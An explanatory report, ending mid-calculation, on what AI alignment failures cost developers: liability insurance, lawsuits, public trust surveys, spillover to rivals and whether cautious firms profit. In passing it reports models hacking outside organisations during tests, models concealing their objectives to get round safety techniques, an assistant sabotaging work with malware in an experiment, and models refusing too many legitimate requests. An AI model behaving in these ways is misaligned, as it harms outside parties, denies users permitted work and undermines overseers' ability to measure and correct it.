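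In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked American regulators to approve exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. The exclusions are therefore available to insurers, but it is unclear how many policies contain them.

Insurers' main worry is that many customers could claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay between about $80 million and $120 million in almost every year, and can set its prices accordingly. But if all 10,000 deployers use the same model, one fault could affect them all. In the extreme case, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which still averages $100 million a year.

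If an insurer excludes AI claims from a business's ordinary liability policy, the business may have to pay when its chatbot defames somebody or gives advice that injures a customer. The policy probably wouldn't have covered a loss like Moffatt's anyway, since general liability insurance rarely covers customers who only lost money. A business that deploys AI can buy special AI cover, which a few insurers have begun to sell, or ask the developer to promise compensation. Large customers may get that promise, but small businesses usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, which tend to limit what the developer owes.

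Developers are affected indirectly when customers delay using AI or demand such promises. They also have trouble insuring themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source said the amount was far lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to pay claims, which a company can do only while investors are willing to keep funding it.

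### How large the costs are beside revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. If it lost 100 lawsuits over deaths and serious injuries at $10 million each, it would owe $1 billion, or about 18 days of revenue at that rate. It could afford that, and the payments would be spread over the years the cases took. Character.AI, with annual revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, could not have survived many such awards without help. The same legal standard puts much more financial pressure on a small developer than on a large one.

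Deployers vary even more in the losses they can absorb. A refund of C$812 is negligible for an airline, but an uninsured injury claim could close a small firm, even though the firm had no way to examine or repair the model.

Large developers may lose more from changes to their products than from damages. Character.AI gave up an age group, and OpenAI will lose some use of ChatGPT if parental controls and age checks put teenagers off. These losses continue after a settlement. Unlike a payment alone, the product changes also reduce the chance of further harm.

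Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its downloading of pirated books, the largest legal bill an AI developer had agreed to pay by the end of 2025. The case had nothing to do with a model's behaviour. The authors could sue together, and copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so nobody had to prove an individual loss. Families suing over chatbots have neither advantage. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the total was more than any regulator had fined an AI developer for what its chatbot did.

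If a similar rule applied to chatbot harm and a court awarded a fixed $1,000 for each of the estimated 3 million images made with Grok, damages would total $3 billion, almost everything that xAI and X earned in 2025. Legislators could also create such pressure through regulators. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that public authorities could make harms to the public financially important to companies by holding them accountable. The maximum fines in Britain and the EU are already large enough to do this, but developers have little reason to fear them until regulators start to finish their cases.

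## Trust in AI companies, and whether one firm's failure hurts or helps its rivals

A customer who stops trusting a chatbot can leave without proving anything in court, so lost trust could cost a developer more than lawsuits and fines have. Americans' trust in AI fell between 2025 and 2026, but more of them were using it. If customers leave one company, its rivals may gain them or may lose customers too.

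### Trust in AI, trust in a company, and use

People can distrust AI in general, have no opinion of Anthropic and still use ChatGPT every day at work. Surveys measure trust in AI, opinions of individual companies and use of their products, but news reports often treat a fall in one as a fall in the others.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, covers all three. The table adds figures from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and a ranking of AI tools by YouGov (2026).

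| Attitude | What the survey asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | How much they trust AI in general (Laughlin) | 1,048 US adults, May 2026 | 36% "not at all", up from 27% in August 2025 |
| Trust in businesses | Whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | US adults, 2026 | 27% "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |
| Trust in a named brand | Whether they trust it "to do the right thing" (Laughlin) | 700 to 5,000 surveys per brand each month | Net trust over the year to April 2026: Gemini +6.0, OpenAI −2.2, xAI −5.5 |
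| Use | Whether they use AI chatbots (Laughlin) | US adults, April 2026 | 49%, up from 31% in May 2024 |
| Preferred product | Which AI tool they like or prefer using most (YouGov) | US adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days | ChatGPT 33.7%, Gemini 18.2%, Claude 6.1% |

The wording of a survey question can change the result more than a year of scandals does. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples. Gallup gave its 3,270 respondents the option of saying that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. About half chose it, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac University's poll of 1,397 people found that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Following one survey over time is therefore safer than comparing two.

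Net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, is also easy to misread. Laughlin calculates it across all adults, so a company that few people know scores close to zero whatever those few think of it. In March and April 2026, Anthropic's net trust was about 8 points and OpenAI's about 9, but 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic and 44% had none of OpenAI. Among people with an opinion, 65% trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI.

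Reputation rankings disagree too, perhaps because people can respect a company and feel little attachment to its product. In May 2026 the Axios Harris Poll 100 ranked Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th among the 100 most visible brands in America (Axios, 2026). That month, a survey of 302 adults gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude a below-average reputation score, and only 23.9% said it matched their values (Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*).

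### Trust before and after a failure

The best evidence that a failure damaged trust in a developer would come from asking people the same question about that developer just before and just after the failure. Morning Consult surveys people every day, which would allow this comparison, but its report gives only yearly changes for individual brands.

A year is too long to isolate the effect of one failure. xAI fell 5.5 points in a year that included Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images, but also Musk's public quarrel with Trump. Perplexity, an AI search company, lost 5.4 points over the same year without a scandal as famous as Grok's. OpenAI's fall of 2.2 points may be noise, because chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 3 points, even with 5,000 responses in each month.

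A monthly survey has figures from before and after OpenAI's late-September disclosures about its agents, although it asks about AI in general. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% and 45% on 1–5 October.

Net favourability rose by 10 points as the bad news came out. If each survey had 1,000 respondents, chance could produce a change of about 8 points, so the true rise may be small, but a steep fall is very unlikely. Much of the improvement came from Republicans, among whom net favourability rose by 16 points in the weeks after Trump held a summit with the heads of AI companies. Net favourability might still have risen more without the disclosures.

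### Why use can rise while trust falls

Average net trust in ten leading AI brands fell from a peak of 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 by April 2026, according to Laughlin, while chatbot use kept growing. Navigator Research found that 56% of Americans used AI weekly in October 2026, seven points more than in December. Of the 45% who disliked AI, 35% used it. If the 35% also refers to weekly use, people who dislike AI make up about 28% of weekly users (0.45 × 0.35 ÷ 0.56).

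Many AI users probably don't need to trust a chatbot to find it useful. They can check a draft email themselves, and some use AI because an employer expects it. Average trust can also fall because people who have never used AI become more hostile to it, which doesn't reduce developers' current sales.

An industry can keep selling its products despite a bad reputation. AI ranks tenth for distrust among the 198 categories that Morning Consult tracks. Tobacco, dating apps and sports betting are distrusted even more and still have plenty of customers. Most people in Britain view AI firms negatively, but they view tobacco and gambling firms far less favourably, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*.

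Lost trust could reduce AI companies' revenue even while use rises, since use might otherwise have risen faster. If distrust kept one in a hundred American adults, or about 2.7 million people, from using a chatbot, and 5% of them would have paid $20 a month, the industry would lose about $32 million a year. That is very little compared with OpenAI's revenue of more than $20 billion. The average business customer spends far more than a consumer, and a national poll would not detect the loss of a few hundred of them.

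AI failures alone also cannot explain why trust fell in America. In the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points in the United States but rose by 9.9 in India, 8.2 in Brazil and 4.6 in Britain. People in all four countries could use the same product and read about the same failures, although American media may have covered them more. Laughlin notes that the American decline coincided with deepfakes, mental-health incidents involving chatbots and layoffs that companies attributed to AI.

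Politics may explain part of the difference. Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. But Gallup found that trust in businesses fell most over a year among Republicans, from 41% to 35%. The two surveys cover different questions and periods, so both results may be right.

### How people react when an AI system errs

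Experiments can isolate the effect of a failure, which polls can't, because the researcher decides who sees it. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion, and later studies followed their design. Participants saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

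A visible mistake can therefore drive people away from a product that is better than the alternative, which in those experiments was a human. But a disappointed ChatGPT user can also try another AI, such as Gemini, so the effect on rivals depends on whether people hold one system's mistake against the others.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether one AI assistant's misconduct affects how people judge others of its kind, using two experiments with 1,404 participants. Participants read about an assistant that either deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind or behaved normally. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely that assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

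| Who participants rated | After normal behaviour | After wrongdoing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant (first experiment) | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The AI assistant, named Ezal (second experiment) | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general, when Ezal was human | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

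When an AI misbehaved, AIs in general received about 40% as much extra blame as that AI did (1.10 ÷ 2.79). When a human misbehaved, the rating of humans in general barely changed. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know that humans vary. They also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, which found the same asymmetry when an algorithm made mistakes in welfare programmes.

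The "double standard" may partly arise because participants already expected humans to behave badly, so one more example did little to change their view. Even after the AI's sabotage, they rated AIs in general as less likely than humans to act immorally. The experiment named no companies and measured moral judgments straight after a short story, so it doesn't show that someone who reads about Grok will cancel a Claude subscription.

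Trust also depends on the type of mistake. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people three chatbot failures: a wrong reservation time, an invented citation, and a suggestion that a woman who liked solving problems go into nursing or teaching. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after either of the other failures. The biased career advice is the closest of the three to an alignment failure. Investors seem to rank failures differently, since Song and colleagues found that accuracy failures lowered share prices most.

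### Whether apologies restore trust

Ashktorab and colleagues also asked participants to choose between three apologies: a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the cause, and an expression of sympathy. Overall, people preferred the explanation and liked the bare apology least. After the biased advice they preferred sympathy, because some felt that a chatbot blaming its training data was making excuses. For the invented citation, the differences in preference could have been due to chance. Every chatbot in the study apologised and then corrected its mistake, so the results can't be used to judge whether any apology restores trust.

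Research on robots addresses that question more directly. The review of earlier work in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) lists combining an explanation with an apology among the most effective ways to repair trust. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate. A broken promise damages trust more than a simpler attempt at repair, and denial can be worse than doing nothing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that in one study of repeated failures, no strategy restored trust to its original level.

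Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a system should accept blame for a failure. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which blaming outside causes worked best. Ashktorab and colleagues cite another in which people kept more trust in a system that accepted fault than in one that shifted the blame.

Laboratory experiments on trust in robots that make mistakes are only a rough guide to trust in companies. If the results do carry over, Google was wise to explain Gemini's image errors in detail without promising that Gemini would never embarrass the company again. xAI apologised for Grok's posts in July 2025, but within months Grok was editing photographs to undress people, so a second apology would probably have achieved less than the first.

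### Shared damage and switching

Spillover from a failure can take the form of shared damage to the whole industry or of customers switching to rivals. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues for shared damage, on the grounds that most people blame "AI" rather than the company responsible. The two kinds predict different things:

| | Shared damage | Switching |
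|---|---|---|
| Rivals' shares | Fall along with the failing firm's | Rise as the failing firm's fall |
| Rivals' sign-ups | Slow down | Speed up |
| Regulation | New rules for every developer | Penalties for the firm at fault |

One firm's failure can hurt a rival by shrinking the market and also help it by increasing its share. Suppose a rival has 20% of a $100 billion market, and a scandal shrinks the market by 3%. The rival's sales fall from $20 billion to $19.4 billion if its share stays the same, but grow to about $20.4 billion if its share rises to 21%. It breaks even at a share of about 20.6%, so a small amount of switching can more than make up for the smaller market.

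Share prices don't clearly support either prediction. On the day Alphabet's shares fell over Bard's mistake, Microsoft's market value passed $2 trillion, which is consistent with rivals gaining from a failure, but Amazon's shares fell, which is consistent with shared damage. Microsoft had also just launched its own chatbot, which may explain its gain. Meta's shares barely moved when Alphabet's dropped after the Gemini scandal, and the industry-wide loss that Durongkadej and colleagues measured among financial firms was too small to distinguish from chance.

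Rivals' shares seem to move in the same direction when news is about something the companies have in common, and in opposite directions when it is about one company's weakness. Johannesson and colleagues give the example of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, which American regulators approved in June 2021. Eli Lilly's shares rose too, because investors thought the approval improved the prospects of Lilly's similar drug. When Intel announced delays, by contrast, shares in its rival AMD rose.

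By that reasoning, rivals had little to fear from Gemini's images or Grok's antisemitic posts, which resulted from their developers' own choices. The Hugging Face breach was more worrying for the industry because Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. A customer who left OpenAI over the breach could not be sure that another company's models were any safer.

There is even less evidence on sign-ups. Visits to Bing rose after its chatbot threatened people, while visits to Google fell slightly, the opposite of what we would expect if users had switched to a rival. Data on trust in individual brands partly support both predictions. Seven of the ten brands in Laughlin's report lost net trust over the year, and the average change was −1.4 points, which could reflect shared damage. But the changes ranged from −5.5 to +6 points, so Americans don't judge all AI companies alike. Gemini's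 gain may be due more to a better product than to another company's scandal.

Many consumers know too little about the alternatives to switch over a developer's conduct. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of 1,690 American adults had heard of ChatGPT, but only 51% had heard of Claude. Navigator Research found that 65% of its respondents were unfamiliar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83% with Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei. Companies that buy AI usually compare several suppliers, so they are more likely to switch than the public.

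Regulators have both targeted individual firms and made rules for the whole industry. Ofcom and the European Commission investigated X alone over Grok's sexualised images, while the EU's ban on systems that digitally undress people applies to every developer. Industry-wide rules also burden careful developers, though the burden may be smaller for those that already comply.

### The autumn of 2026

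The clearest case for shared damage would be the autumn of 2026, when AI companies seemed to lose public favour together. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, published on 14 November, describes four kinds of trouble:

- Safety: the Hugging Face breach led to a series of further disclosures, and AI executives themselves warned of the dangers.
- Politics: in the midterm elections, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures, and Democrats won control of Congress and began planning AI bills.
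- Finance: technology shares tumbled, and projections for Anthropic's market value came in roughly $600 billion below what investors had envisioned months earlier.
- Leadership: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal, and the chip maker's shares fell 13% in a week.

Alignment failures were clearly involved in the first of these, but their role in the rest is uncertain. They had little to do with what happened to Nvidia that week, which centred on Huang. The board re-hired him two weeks after he resigned, according to YouGov's *On Monday, the board of Nvidia announced it had re-hired Jensen Huang* (2026). Voters had reasons other than misbehaving models to oppose data centres, such as higher electricity bills.

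Anthropic's $600 billion shortfall is harder to interpret. Safety scares, the fall in technology shares, the prospect of a less friendly Congress and unrealistic early hopes could all have contributed. Alignment failures would have cost Anthropic's owners $30 billion if they caused 5% of the shortfall, and $300 billion if they caused half. There is no public evidence for one figure over the other.

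An event study could not separate these causes, which overlapped for weeks and influenced one another. The breach probably made executives' warnings more credible, and both may have encouraged politicians to promise new laws. Some of the political trouble could therefore be an indirect result of alignment failures.

News coverage is the evidence most directly linked to the breach. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) summarises a study by the media analysis firm CARMA of 3,481 articles from July to September. The study found that the breach became part of a wider story about AI escaping human control. Positive articles fell from 47% of coverage in the first half of the year to 32%, while balanced articles rose from 12% to 32%. If the remaining articles were all negative, their share fell from 41% to 36%, so positive coverage seems to have been replaced more by balanced coverage than by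 negative coverage.

The polls don't show a sudden collapse in trust either. Gallup and Morning Consult recorded their declines in May, two months before the breach. Pew surveyed 3,488 Americans in June and found that 52% were already more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Roser. Navigator Research's improvement came in early October, after most of the safety disclosures but before the election, the worst of the share price falls and Huang's resignation. Any collapse in November would have come after these polls, when there were several other reasons for trust to fall.

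## Whether less cautious developers pay more

If customers and investors blamed only the company at fault for an alignment failure, careless developers would lose business to careful ones, and safety work would partly pay for itself. The argument has four premises:

- Developers that take less care have more alignment failures.
- Those failures become visible.
- Buyers and investors punish the developer responsible.
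- The punishment costs the developer more than it gained by moving faster.

If the first three premises are true, careless developers lose more than careful ones. Carelessness is bad business only if the fourth is also true. Each premise is plausible, but if each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24% (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

### Care and the number of failures

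Leading AI models differ widely in how safely they behave when working as autonomous agents, according to a tracker of AI risks described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

Carelessness may explain the gap, but so may a lack of money. A developer with less money may spend less on safety and also build a less capable model, which misunderstands its instructions more often. xAI better fits the idea that less cautious developers suffer more from alignment failures. It faced two international scandals over Grok within about six months, and its safety team was reportedly tiny.

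Some evidence also comes from companies that don't develop AI. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) uses ESG scores, which are rating agencies' assessments of how well companies manage environmental, social and governance risks. Companies with better scores in October 2022 were significantly less likely to suffer cyberattacks and data breaches over the next two years. The scores came first, so those incidents cannot have lowered them.

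The main objection is that careful developers may also have the most opportunities to fail. OpenAI and Anthropic get the best safety grades from outside experts, yet both had models that hacked real organisations in 2026. Both also run a very large number of tests on very capable agents. As a hypothetical example, a developer whose agents fail once per million tasks would see 50 failures in 50 million tasks, while one whose agents fail five times per million would see 10 in 2 million. The first developer would have five times as many failures even though its agents are five times as safe. A fair comparison would need to count tasks as well as failures.

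### Which failures come to light

Some careless developers can hide little because their models misbehave in public, as Grok did in its replies on X. Misbehavior inside a company's own test systems is much easier to miss, and careful developers are more likely to notice it. Anthropic, for example, found its own hacking incidents only by searching its old test runs.

A careful developer can look worse than a careless one because it finds and publishes a larger share of its failures. For example, if a careless developer has 20 failures and 20% become public, people hear about four. If a careful developer has 10 failures and publishes 60% of them, people hear about six.

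Even a developer that searches hard for alignment failures may detect fewer of them in future. In the prospectus for its share listing, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

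### What buyers punish

Surveys do not establish how much business buyers care about a developer's caution. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* draws on a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI for their organisations, and lists reliability, security and business value as concerns. These overlap with safety, but a buyer can want a reliable product without caring whether its developer would pause a dangerous training run. To find out how much buyers value caution, researchers would have to ask them whether they would accept a higher price or a later release for a safer product.

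Buyers do object to some kinds of caution. Anthropic's customers complained that its Fable and Mythos models refused too many legitimate requests, and in September 2026 the company released versions with looser safeguards. It said the safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic had also required business customers to let it store their data for safety monitoring, but it developed a way to drop that requirement.

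The storage rule may have cost Anthropic sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the rule among the likely reasons why the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, along with several unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Customers complain more about needless refusals than about serious alignment failures, probably because every such refusal annoys them and most never experience a serious failure.

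OpenAI's sales give mixed evidence on whether customers punished the company for the Hugging Face breach. Its revenue was $10 billion between July and September, the quarter in which the breach became public. That was up about 50% from the previous quarter, matching Anthropic's growth (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026)). But at the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier. If it had kept growing by 50% a quarter, it would have reached about $66 billion a year.

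That standstill began just after OpenAI's disclosures in late September, so lost trust may have contributed. But OpenAI had been falling short of its own expectations since before the breach. It missed its targets for revenue and weekly users in 2025 and lost ground in the coding market to Anthropic and Google, according to City AM's *OpenAI-linked shares plummet after it fails to hit growth targets*. Anthropic also released a stronger model in November. Two months of flat sales are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

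### Share returns after ChatGPT's release

The best statistical evidence that investors penalise poor risk management comes from the release of ChatGPT rather than from an AI failure. Ceccarelli and Wang measured the returns of listed American companies from one trading day before the release on 30 November 2022 to ten trading days after it. The fifth of companies with the lowest overall ESG scores had an average cumulative abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with 1.0% for the top fifth. They argue that ChatGPT made investors think about leaks of private data, discrimination and other AI-related harms, and that investors marked down the companies least prepared for them.

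Several details support this reading. The effect was strongest at companies with high exposure to AI, meaning those above the median in growth of AI-skilled staff, share of work that AI could do, and amount of data held. Among these, companies in the bottom fifth did a further 4.8 percentage points worse. The social part of the score mattered most, especially its ratings for data privacy and security.

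Ceccarelli and Wang also checked whether investors simply expected lower profits from companies with low scores. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between high-scoring and low-scoring companies, but options that pay out in a crash became relatively more expensive for the low-scoring ones. Investors therefore seem to have wanted more compensation for the risk of a disaster.

The market punished the worst companies more than it rewarded the best. The bottom fifth did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, and the differences among the rest were too small to distinguish from chance. Ceccarelli and Wang's model predicts this pattern:

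chance of a damaging event = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here z is how heavily a company uses AI and s is how well it manages the risks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The number p₀ is the chance that remains whatever the company does, and η sets how much bad management adds to it. With the invented values p₀ = 1%, η = 10% and z = 1, improving s from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance from 7.4% to 4.6%, while improving s from 0.8 to 1 cuts it only from 1.4% to 1%. If AI developers face a similar curve, xAI could gain a lot from modest improvements, while Anthropic would gain little by being safer than OpenAI.

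That is a big assumption, because the study is mostly about companies that use AI. Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies so that hopes for AI developers' own profits would not distort the results. All the returns also come from the same two weeks, when other news was affecting investors. On the day ChatGPT was released, the head of the US central bank signalled slower interest-rate rises, which sent shares up sharply. But Ceccarelli and Wang adjusted for industry and sensitivity to the market, and they found a similar pattern when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, so the results are hard to explain as coincidence.

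Later returns are harder to reconcile with a lasting penalty. Over 2023 and 2024, among companies with high exposure to AI, an investor who bought the lowest-rated fifth and bet against the highest-rated fifth would have gained around 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the reward for bearing the risk of a disaster. But if investors had demanded that much extra return, about 24% a year, the lowest-rated shares should have fallen far more than 4 points relative to the highest-rated at the start. Luck or unexpectedly good news probably explains most of the gain, and shareholders who held on to a badly rated company came out well ahead.

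### Five developers compared

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest outside comparison of developers' caution. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their risk assessments, safety policies and openness. Scores follow the American university scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

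In the table, "business share" means a developer's share of what companies spend on building AI models into their own software. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's share at 55%, nearly twice OpenAI's. That leaves roughly 15% to 17% for all other developers combined.

| Developer | Safety grade, July 2026 | Major visible failures | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Valuation | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
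| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Three hacks of outside organisations during tests (2026) | $17 billion | $1.5 trillion at its November listing | 55% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Sycophantic GPT-4o (2025), Hugging Face breach and later disclosures (2026) | $10 billion | $852 billion in March, $1.25 trillion sought by December | 28% to 30% |
| Google | C (2.01) | Gemini's historical images, Gemini telling a student to die (2024) | No comparable figure | $4.11 trillion in August, for all of Alphabet | Part of the remainder |
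| Meta | D+ (1.32) | One incident during tests (2026) | No comparable figure | Mostly reflects advertising | Part of the remainder |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Antisemitic posts (2025), sexualised images (2025–26) | $7.56 billion, for SpaceX's whole AI business | $250 billion in February, including X | Part of the remainder |

The table appears to support the claim that more cautious developers do better commercially. Anthropic has the best grade, the most revenue of the three companies with comparable figures, and the largest business share. xAI has the worst grade and the least revenue, about half of which comes from renting out computers.

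Three companies can stand in only six possible orders, however, so a perfect match between grades and revenue would happen by chance one time in six. Including all five helps less than one might expect. The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With five companies, the formula reduces to 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared rank differences. If the two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring companies, each of those companies is off by one rank, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

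With only five companies, a correlation of 0.9 fails the usual 5% significance test. Five companies can be ranked in 120 possible orders. One agrees perfectly and four others give a correlation of 0.9. A two-sided test also counts the five orders that disagree just as strongly, so the p-value is 10 ÷ 120, or 0.083. Only a perfect correlation passes, with a p-value of 2 ÷ 120, or 0.017. Valuations cannot produce one because Alphabet, which ranks third on safety, is worth more than higher-ranked Anthropic.

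With all nine companies in the index, a correlation of 0.7 would be enough. But three of the other four are Chinese and the fourth is French, so differences between national markets would affect the comparison.

The grades also have weaknesses. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The experts also considered news articles, so a scandal can lower a company's grade, which partly builds in a link between bad grades and scandals. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's breach. Even a strong correlation would not show which way the influence runs, because a company with high revenue can afford more safety staff.

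Differences in caution may also be shrinking. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If the most careful developers relax along with the rest, it becomes harder to measure the value of caution by comparing developers.

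### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic is the most important test case because it presents itself as a safety company and has outsold its rivals. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

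Anthropic lost government work because of the refusal. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The direct loss of revenue was small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract had a $200 million ceiling, the same as xAI's, and Anthropic took in about $185 million a day between July and September.

Other customers matter more. The prospectus warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) highlighted the same concern. Like other risk disclosures, this warning doesn't show that any customer has left.

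Some customers may have chosen Anthropic because it stood up to the Pentagon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that the company's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter. That quarter seems to have ended in June, four months after the dispute began. But revenue had already grown 12-fold in 2025, so the later growth does not show that the dispute attracted customers, though it does make a large loss of customers unlikely.

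In this dispute, the government penalized the developer for its caution, since no model had misbehaved. The same government had bought Grok within three months of Grok producing output that praised Hitler. With this buyer at least, a developer that restricted how its product could be used did worse than one whose product had failed in public.

### Ability or caution

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's growth is that its models are good at programming, which businesses pay a lot for. The slowdown in its growth in the third quarter supports this. Mowshowitz puts revenue growth over that quarter at 45% and attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to competitors'. If customers had been choosing Anthropic for its caution, more should have switched to it that summer, when OpenAI's breach was in the news.

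They may have had less reason to, because Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents of its own within weeks. Caution and ability are also hard to separate. A model that follows instructions closely and doesn't invent results is both better aligned and a better programmer, so part of what customers pay for may come from alignment work. If so, safety research earns money through the product, even if nobody punishes failures.

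A change within one company is easier to interpret than a difference between companies, because much else about the company stays the same. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). Investors had valued the company at $380 billion that month. They valued it at $965 billion in the next funding round (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*) and at $1.5 trillion in November.

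Any penalty investors imposed on Anthropic for relaxing its policy was too small to offset its growth. They might have paid even more if it had kept the commitment, or they might have paid less, since some investors see caution as a drawback. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission against shareholders' interests, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount its shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might consider the company "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot.

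Many people deny that Anthropic is cautious. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" the day before its shares began trading. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. *AISN #86* (2026), the organisers' newsletter, reports more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing.

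The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the top grade but criticised its "questionable military engagements". These include a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, and that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision (Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

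The share price doesn't suggest that the statement worried investors for long. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They traded at about that price a few days after listing and at more than $110 on 1 December. Funds that track large companies were buying the shares at the time, which may explain much of the rise.

People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from Anthropic's success, depending on whether they think the company is careful. Those who think it is can say that the most careful developer has earned the most. The statement's signers can accept the same revenue figures and conclude that a company can earn a fortune by talking about safety while racing ahead.

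### When extra care pays

The fourth premise compares the cost of failures with the gain from speed. For a developer that cares only about money, extra care is worthwhile if:

reduction in expected loss > cost of the care + revenue lost by waiting

Imagine a developer with a new model that will bring in $5.2 billion a year, or $100 million a week. It could spend $50 million on safety work that takes one week and cuts the chance of a serious alignment failure from 20% to 10%. The total cost is $150 million. If a quarter of failures become public, the developer breaks even when a public failure costs:

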